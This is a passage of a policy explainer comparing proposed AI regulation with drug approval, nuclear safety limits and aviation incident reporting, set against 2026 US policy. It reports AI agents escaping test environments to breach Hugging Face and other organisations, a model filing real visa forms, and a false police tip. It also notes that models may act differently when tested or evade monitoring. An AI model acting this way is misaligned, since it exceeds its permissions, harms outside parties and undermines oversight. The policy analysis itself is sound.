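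The White House retreated the same day. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

The draft order that followed was much weaker than Hassett's comparison had suggested. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme that would have given the government 90 days of access to a model before launch. President Trump nevertheless called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

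He signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June without a ceremony. It cuts the period of access to the 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in its section on the scheme authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, judged the order substantially the same as the rejected draft apart from the shorter period.

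The government soon showed that it could stop a release without a licensing system. Later in June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), the controls barred foreign nationals, even those living in the US, from using the models. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, and released it on 9 July.

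The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary testing framework. The White House said the framework was ready but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed it in Washington. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

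The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for its release. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The accord six companies signed with the White House later in September is also voluntary.

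A binding approval requirement would probably need a new law. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, legal scholars and a former White House adviser discuss why the US president has no clear legal authority to require vetting before release (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026).

### Two kinds of error

A regulator that must approve AI models before release can approve a dangerous one or block a safe one. Suppose it reviews 100 models, of which five are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones.

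| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe models | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |

The regulator releases one dangerous model and holds back nine or ten safe ones. About 70% of the models it stops are harmless, because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. Approval still lowers the chance that a model on the market is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%.

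Whether this is a good bargain depends on what each error costs. Suppose that holding back a safe model costs the public £10 million in lost benefits. The regulator could also use a stricter test, which catches 95% of dangerous models but wrongly stops 30% of safe ones. The total cost of errors, in millions of pounds, would be:

| Damage from one dangerous model | No approval | Original test | Stricter test |
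|---|---|---|---|
| £20 million | 100 | 115 | 290 |
| £100 million | 500 | 195 | 310 |
| £1 billion | 5,000 | 1,095 | 535 |

The original test prevents four dangerous releases but costs £95 million by holding back safe models, so it is worth having if a dangerous model would do more than about £24 million of damage. The stricter test is better only if the damage would exceed about £253 million. If holding back a safe model cost £100 million instead of £10 million, both thresholds would be ten times as high.

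Reviews also delay the models that pass. If each of the 100 models waits a month and each delay costs £1 million, the threshold for the original test roughly doubles to £49 million.

Testing is also harder to justify when fewer models are dangerous. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the original test would need to prevent at least £124 million of damage per dangerous model, even without counting the delay. This is a strong reason to review only the most capable models, which are more likely to be dangerous and could do more damage.

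The calculation's weakness is that nobody knows the real error rates for AI models. Prasad and Makary can work out how often a useless drug would pass a trial by luck, but there is no comparable figure for how often a dangerous AI model would pass its tests, and some models may behave differently when they detect a test.

### Does delay cost lives?

Critics of drug approval argue that regulators pay too little attention to the harm caused by holding back good products. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes two such harms. "Drug lag" is the suffering and death that occur while patients wait for a treatment. "Drug loss" occurs when a company abandons a drug because approval would cost too much.

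*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that the public blames the FDA for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a good one. An official facing that blame might choose the stricter test in every row of the table, even when it leads to worse results overall. An AI regulator would face similar pressure. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, Marchand warns that such a regulator could block services that would save patients' lives because of a vague fear of bad advice.

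Prasad and Makary put the average time to bring a drug to market at well over seven years, but the FDA's own review takes only about ten months, or six for priority drugs. Research and trials take up most of the rest. The economist Tomas Philipson says in Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* that most of the delay comes from showing that drugs work, not that they are safe. Estimates like the "$10 trillion fix" in the article's headline are very uncertain, because nobody can observe the drugs that companies never developed. Drugs with faster reviews also have a higher rate of safety problems, which suggests that faster approval carries risks.

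An AI regulator could avoid much of this delay by testing only for danger. Users can usually tell whether a chatbot is useful, whereas a patient can't easily tell whether a drug worked or the illness passed on its own. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often produce new AI models within months. A review that long would be impractical for AI, but a 30-day review would delay releases far less.

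Delay also does less harm when people already have a good alternative. Users who wait a month for a slightly better model can use the existing one in the meantime, so they lose only a month of the improvement. The loss could be much larger if the new model would help hospitals repair dangerous software flaws or help scientists find a treatment.

A regulator needs enough reviewers to meet a short deadline. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed 40 model evaluations by May 2026 with about 30 staff. Federal News Network reports that it had received $30 million since 2024, while one think tank close to the administration recommended $50–100 million a year. In 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees, partly to clear a backlog of drug applications, but an AI regulator funded this way could become dependent on the developers it oversees.

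### A model is not a fixed molecule

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that AI models differ from drugs in a more basic way. A drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, whereas a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developers can't predict all its failures. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would give people "at most a false sense of security".

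This argument is convincing against certifying a general-purpose model as safe for everything, but weaker against stopping a model that has failed a particular test. If a model can break into a hospital's network during an evaluation, the regulator has learned something important, even though passing the test would not have proved the model safe.

Medicines are also less predictable than the argument implies. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* explains that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved. Regulators therefore approve a drug for stated uses and monitor its effects afterwards. A narrow AI product could be regulated the same way. For example, a financial regulator might approve one version of the bank's payment agent and require a new test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. This would work less well for a general chatbot,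 because its users decide what to do with it.

Staged release is another way to deal with uncertainty. A developer gives a small group access, looks for problems, and then admits more people, much as drug trials grow from dozens of participants to thousands. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos and added another 150 organisations in June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). In the example of 100 models, where one dangerous model passes the test, a limited release that exposed such dangers half the time would reduce the expected number reaching the general public from one to a half.

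However, staged release works only if the first users can reveal the danger. A bank's security team will look for flaws in its own software, but it may not find the tricks that a fraudster would try. Staged release also offers little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, so a review before publication may be the last chance to prevent harm.

For models that stay on the developer's servers, monitoring after release can catch some problems that testing missed. Davies and Smakman recommend giving regulators the power to demand information and investigate harms. Without that power, a regulator might learn about a dangerous update only from the news.

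Lyons would rely instead on lawsuits and companies' own interest in avoiding disasters, and points out that Anthropic limited access to Mythos without a government order. But one company's restraint is weak evidence of what its competitors would do. Lawsuits can compensate a bank's customers when its AI agent pays forged invoices, but they are much less useful for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the developer or kill the people who would have sued.

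### Approval as a political weapon

A government that can block a product can use this power to punish a company it dislikes. The Center for Data Innovation warns that developers might face delays for political reasons. Londoño, writing for Cato, argues that this has in effect already begun. He calls the voluntary system "a licensing system in disguise", because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models without a published standard for what made them dangerous.

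Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract, so it is reasonable to suspect retaliation. But another company had also reported a way around Fable's safeguards, which could have been a real security concern. The government published no evaluation, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

The episode is better evidence against secret, informal control than against approval by law. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but concedes that a formal system would offer more due process, including published reasons and a chance to appeal. Drug law already has such protections. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* gives the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, unless the company agrees to more time. Görgen notes that companies can also challenge the FDA in court, whereas the NSA's evaluations are classified.

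These protections would reduce political interference but not rule it out. Londoño thinks even the FDA has sometimes demanded extra reviews for political reasons. US courts might also object to an approval rule for AI if they treated models as a form of speech, because the Constitution restricts laws that require permission to speak.

Requiring approval could also protect large companies from competition. Lyons argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance costs that would stop a start-up, and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a licensing scheme in 2023. Requiring approval only for the most capable models would spare most small developers, but not a small team that released a highly capable open-weight model. Regulators who drafted a framework mainly with large companies could easily overlook that team's circumstances.

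### Models already in use inside the company

An approval rule that applies only at release does not cover anything a model does before then. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues, in an article carried by Encode, that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use frontier models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and could lengthen the period in which a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't examine.

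Models have already hacked into systems during developers' own work. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then confirmed three similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four break-ins, all during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. A rule about public release would not have covered those tests.

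Drug companies also need the FDA's permission at an earlier stage, before they give a new drug to the first volunteer. The closest equivalent for AI would be a review before a developer connects a new model to the internet or lets it work on the company's own systems. Inspectors would need far more access to developers than the June order provides. The order lets developers ask whether a model under development falls within the scheme, but it ties the 30 days of government access to a planned release, so the 30 days never begin if a company keeps a model for its own use.

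## Can AI be held to numerical safety limits, as nuclear plants are?

No AI developer can yet show that a frontier model meets a numerical safety limit, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Nuclear engineers can attempt to estimate that risk for a reactor because they understand how its parts work and have data on how often many of them fail. But US regulators combine estimates of how often accidents will happen with a separate requirement that each plant can survive a list of severe accidents, so a plant cannot get a licence just by meeting a number.

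### Two ways to check a reactor

In deterministic safety analysis, engineers check whether a plant would survive a fixed list of severe accidents. For example, they assume that a pipe breaks and drains the cooling water from the reactor, and that the worst single failure in the safety systems happens at the same time. They work out whether the emergency cooling would still prevent damage to the core, where the fuel is. The plant either passes or fails, and the engineers do not calculate how likely the accident is.

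A plant could pass every such test and still melt down through a chain of smaller failures that the tests didn't cover. Engineers look for these chains with probabilistic safety analysis, using event trees and fault trees to trace thousands of possible accidents and estimate how often each would occur. Touzet and colleagues explain that this analysis is meant to be realistic, whereas deterministic analysis is deliberately pessimistic.

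A full probabilistic analysis has three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged. Level 2 estimates how likely the containment building is to fail and release radioactive material. Level 3 estimates the harm to people and the environment outside the plant. Suppose core damage happens once in 10,000 years, containment then fails one time in ten, and each release kills 50 people on average. The plant would cause an average of 0.0005 deaths a year, or one every 2,000 years.

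### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

US regulators worked without such estimates for about two decades. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, told Congress in 1956 that dangerous reactor accidents should be acceptably unlikely, but it had no method for calculating their probability.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to develop one. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the plan persuaded Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, but that he worried about starting before anyone knew how to do it.

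The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, took three years and cost $3 million. It greatly improved the fault-tree methods that NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed. Although its data were limited, its summary presented very low accident probabilities with great confidence. An article also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, traces the study's troubles to the Atomic Energy Commission's role as a promoter of nuclear power.

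The NRC, which had taken over regulating reactors, set up an outside committee in 1977 to review the study. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC accepted these findings and told its staff to use probabilistic methods with caution.

Two months later, in March 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes both played a part, and the study had identified both as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Deterministic analysis had struggled to predict such a combination of equipment failure and human error. Official inquiries called for more use of probabilistic methods, and the NRC gradually resumed using them.

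The study was much better at finding weak points than at calculating the total risk. AI risk models may be useful in the same way. A model of an attack on a hospital could show that backups matter most, even if nobody trusts its estimate of the total risk.

### How safe is safe enough?

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, and the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* gives their history. They include two numerical objectives:

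- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the first objective allows a plant to add a risk of one in two million.

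The NRC also uses simpler benchmarks. The main one is that core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. For a single reactor, this means a 0.4% chance over 40 years. But the world has roughly 400 reactors, and if all of them only just met the benchmark, the expected number of accidents would be:

400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years

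The chance of at least one accident would be 33% in any ten years and 63% in any 25. Under another NRC benchmark, containment should fail in no more than one in ten of these accidents, or about once every 250 years. A limit for each AI model would likewise let the total risk grow as developers released more models.

The calculations behind such figures can be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, compared two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, that shared a design and an owner. Engineers had calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, but recalculations cut the difference to a factor of two. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors had been far less reliable in practice than estimated.

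The NRC decided in 1990 that its estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Plants must instead comply with detailed engineering rules, and the NRC uses the safety goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough. The 1986 policy "was not a regulation", according to an NRC staff paper.

Once a company meets a fixed limit, it has little reason to reduce risk further. Some regulators therefore also require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

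The invented bank, for example, loses £160,000 a year because its payment agent obeys forged invoices. A new check that halved these losses would save £80,000 a year, so the bank should clearly adopt it if it costs £50,000 a year. The bank would probably have to adopt it even at £100,000, because the cost would be only slightly higher than the benefit, but not at £2 million.

This calculation is harder when the harm is death, because somebody has to decide how much to spend to prevent it. In 1980 an NRC advisory committee suggested spending up to $5 million to prevent each early death and up to $1 million to prevent each delayed death from cancer. The 1986 policy included no such figure.

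### What AI has instead

Developers' own limits mostly describe what a model can do, not how often it may cause harm. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

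In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the threshold in words, as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework after Astra had come close to this threshold. The revision may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. But a nuclear operator could not rewrite its safety limits when its reactor was about to break them, because the NRC sets those limits.

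The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, but leaves each company to propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it assesses these risks under EU and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's threshold for such a risk is close to that in California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. This threshold specifies how severe an incident must be to count, but not how often one would be acceptable.

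OpenAI also began introducing safety cases in 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

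| Approach | Who decides what is acceptable? | Is the limit a number? |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety goals | The NRC, a government agency | Yes, but it is a goal, not a licence condition |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee | No, a description of what the model can do |
| EU code of practice | Each company, supervised by the European Commission | Not necessarily |
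| OpenAI's safety cases | Senior leaders at the company | No |

### AI has no reactor physics

Engineers can use physical laws to predict what will happen to a reactor that loses its cooling water. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable theory. Developers know that more data and computing power tend to produce a more capable model, but they can't derive a model's behaviour from its design.

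This makes very small probabilities especially hard to establish. Suppose a reactor's normal cooling fails once in 100 years, and each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three will happen together about once in a million years. Engineers can test the pumps separately, and about 300 tests without a failure would give them 95% confidence that a pump fails less than one time in 100. Without data on the parts, they would need about three million years of accident-free operation to be equally confident that the whole reactor fails less than once in a million years. A language model is closer to this second case, because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates.

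Deterministic analysis is also difficult. People can use a general-purpose model in so many ways that no list of severe accidents would be reasonably complete. Unlike a broken pipe in a nuclear plant, a model may find a way around a safety rule. Testers can't stage a real loss of control to see whether the safeguards work.

A numerical limit would also need a unit of exposure. A reactor-year describes one machine at one site, but a single AI model could answer a few thousand questions in a year or run as a million agents.

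These are strong reasons to doubt any numerical guarantee for a whole frontier model, but weaker reasons to reject numerical limits on the systems around it.

### Parts that engineers can prove safe

The bank could put an ordinary program between its payment agent and its accounts that rejects any payment above £1,000 to a new recipient. Engineers could check this program thoroughly, perhaps with a mathematical proof, and the cap would hold whatever the agent did. However, a fraudster could get the agent to make a hundred payments of £900 unless the program also limited the daily total. It would be much harder to prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice, because nobody can define dangerous advice precisely enough.

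Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, in which inspectors certify a submarine using facts they can check, such as measurements and test results. Inspectors don't accept probability estimates for certification, although engineers use them to study new technologies such as lithium-ion batteries. No current frontier model could meet this standard. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI designs, but this would help future systems more than existing ones.

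Developers can also combine several imperfect safeguards. A reactor has metal tubes around its fuel, a steel vessel around the core, and a concrete containment building, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar "defense in depth", with isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. These layers are less reliable if they share a weakness. A model that can break out of its test environment may also be good at avoiding monitoring.

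### Limits on warning signs

Core damage may not harm anyone outside a plant, because the containment may hold. The NRC sets a benchmark for it partly because it is easier to estimate than deaths. AI regulators could similarly set limits on warning signs they can measure. They might limit the share of tests in which an agent takes an unauthorised action, or require a monitoring system to raise the alarm within an hour. AISI's system would have failed to meet the one-hour limit in July 2026, when it took three days to raise the alarm.

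OpenAI has suggested limits on capabilities themselves. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI has not proposed an exact threshold.

Perplexity is easy to measure, but nobody has established how a particular score relates to the chance of harm. Nuclear engineers use Levels 2 and 3 of probabilistic risk assessment to connect core damage to deaths, and even they have had trouble choosing a good substitute measure for deaths. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Its staff later found that any definition of "large release" would make this guideline several orders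 of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and in 1993 the NRC stopped trying to define the term. An AI regulator could just as easily choose a limit that was far too strict or far too lax.

### Do safety cases invite bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. The people who write them look for evidence that a system is safe and unconsciously overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants them to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Touzet and colleagues discuss her criticism and add that a convincing argument can hide plausible failures that nobody has examined.

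According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's procedure includes a version of this idea. A member of another team writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors must also have enough access to check the argument.

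This is better than letting the training team approve its own work, but most of these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. The history of the Reactor Safety Study suggests that independence matters. An agency with an interest in promoting nuclear power produced an overconfident summary, and outsiders were able to expose the problem because the study was public. If a developer keeps its safety case secret, outside experts can't correct it in the same way.

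Independent reviewers would still find some arguments hard to judge. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes an early safety case that considered nine pathways to harm and argued that the risk from each was low. Even if reviewers were 99% sure of each of nine independent claims, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one was wrong.

### An AI agency modelled on the NRC

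Several of the works Hatz reviewed recommend a single AI safety body that borrows from the NRC or the FAA. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Hatz also found support for monitoring models during development as well as after release, and for giving the agency its own technical experts. Under some proposals, private auditors would check a company's management and security, while the public body would run the most safety-critical tests itself.

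Touzet and colleagues describe how such an agency might use numbers. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit their work, and the agency would compare the results with limits on acceptable harm before allowing a model's release. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept.

An agency could begin by requiring tested safeguards, such as payment caps and prompt alarms, and collecting data on how often they fail, before setting numerical limits for whole models. US nuclear regulation developed in roughly this order, with engineering rules long before the 1975 study and numerical goals only in 1986. This approach would be too slow for some AI hazards, though, since a regulator can't wait for failure data on a catastrophe.

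OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities. Such rules could help an agency get started, but they might not include numerical risk limits.

### Did the NRC stifle new reactors?

Critics of a nuclear-style agency argue that the NRC made reactors too expensive to build. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect people from remote risks without enough regard for the cost. He pointed out that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

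Some of the NRC's own statements support this charge. In 1990 it found that a sample of plants had done better than its health objectives required, and said this "may or may not" reflect excessive conservatism in its rules. Since 1995 its policy has been to use probabilistic analysis to reduce "unnecessary conservatism", which suggests that some rules had been stricter than necessary.

Excessive caution about reactors could also cause deaths. The NRC's advisory committee estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. It proposed a goal for nuclear plants of fewer than two cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity. If a rule blocked a reactor that met this goal, and a coal plant took its place, more people would die.

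But new reactors also faced obstacles other than the NRC. In 2012 it licensed two in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors started operating in 2023 and 2024, years behind schedule, and the owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after its costs soared. NRC rules may still have added to both projects' construction costs. A generous safety margin can also be sensible when estimates are unreliable, as they were for General Electric's backup shutdown system.

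This evidence shows why an agency should consider the dangers of the alternatives, although it does not show how many reactors companies would have built under a more lenient regulator. Under the NRC's 1986 goals, nuclear power should be about as safe as, or safer than, competing ways to generate electricity. An AI agency with a similar goal would have to count the deaths driverless cars prevent by replacing human drivers, as well as the deaths they cause.

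## Would aviation's way of reporting and investigating accidents work for AI?

Aviation's system could work for AI, but current AI laws include little more than its first step, mandatory accident reports. Their reporting thresholds are so high that the best-known AI incidents of 2026 may not have met them, and none of these laws guarantees an independent investigation. AI companies can also go months without noticing an incident, a problem airlines rarely face.

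### How aviation learns from accidents

Under US rules, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. The operator must do the same after certain serious incidents, such as a fire during a flight, even if nobody is hurt.

Many near misses reach the authorities through a separate, confidential channel, which was created in response to a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

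The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because it has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts remove identifying details before they share the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out another way. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

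The NTSB investigates accidents but does not write or enforce the rules. In the 1970s Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. The separation matters because a regulator may have helped cause an accident. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to the Army and to the FAA, whose controllers were managing the traffic.

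That investigation took a year and produced over 19,000 pages of public evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB (2026). Airlines, manufacturers and outside experts can use the evidence to check the conclusions. But the NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department, but can reject them.

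### What the system has achieved

The risk of death for airline passengers worldwide fell nearly fortyfold, from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to a 2024 estimate by Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague. Reporting and investigation were not the only causes, because engines, radar and pilot training also improved. Some of those improvements came from accident investigations, which makes the effects even harder to separate.

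There is better evidence that investigations can identify specific fixes. After the 2025 collision, the NTSB simulated what would have happened if the airliner had carried ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns pilots about nearby traffic. The crew would have received alerts 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. That would have given them much more time to avoid the helicopter, though they might still not have avoided it.

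Aviation's system often fails to produce the public reports that others could learn from. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that investigators publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they examine under international rules. These reports are generally due within a year, but China has yet to publish one on a 2022 China Eastern crash. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation, which promotes aviation safety, said that investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of qualified staff. Some cases are also sensitive because investigators suspect that someone crashed the aircraft on purpose.

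An AI investigator could easily have both problems. It would compete with developers for the few people who understand frontier models, and some incidents would involve national security.

A published report may also change little. The NTSB wants the FAA to require ADS-B In on all aircraft flying where they must already broadcast their positions. In response to the collision, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. De Vries (2026) explains in *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* that the House bill would ask the FAA to draft rules for "the best locator technology" instead of requiring ADS-B In outright. It would also exempt some business jets and small aircraft. The NTSB had refused to support the House bill as introduced because it would not fully implement the recommendations.

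Congress left for its August 2026 recess without reconciling the two bills, so none of the 50 recommendations had become law a year and a half after the collision. An AI investigator might have more success with fixes that a developer can make itself, such as disconnecting a test from the internet, than with those that need a new law.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In several AI incidents in 2026, agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, though no AI incident that year was as severe as an air crash. Companies often disclosed these break-ins weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to The Next Web's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

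In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents left their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed the breach in July and notified the European Union's AI Office. It also published a technical report and let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank.

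OpenAI was slower to report another break-in, described in *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). After discovering that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation.

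Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September.

In October Anthropic disclosed further cases, involving live government websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but the public did not learn of it until about five months after the first application.

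Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met the states' thresholds, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report one. The visa applications and the false tip don't appear to meet California's definition either, since nobody was hurt. In the US, the companies therefore largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

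The Philadelphia case also shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that start at discovery, such as California's. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so that kind of deadline would have done little to shorten it. An airline can hardly overlook a crash, but a developer that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents to report. Rules for AI therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

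### What companies have to report

AI reporting duties differ widely in what they cover, and none of them matches aviation's combination of an immediate report and an independent investigation.

| System | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does an investigation follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | An accident or a listed serious incident | Immediately | NTSB | Yes, by the NTSB |
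| California (SB 53) | A critical safety incident, which in most cases requires death, injury or a catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority such as the police | Not automatically |
| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Not automatically |
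| EU (AI Act), for the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | The AI Office can demand information, but the rules require no independent investigation |
| US federal process, begun in October 2026 | A control incident or near miss | The White House task force wants immediate disclosure, but no law sets a deadline | NIST, the NSA and CISA | The developer should analyse the causes itself |

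New York and Illinois shorten California's deadline but keep its narrow definition. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in a case like the Hugging Face breach, which fell outside that definition.

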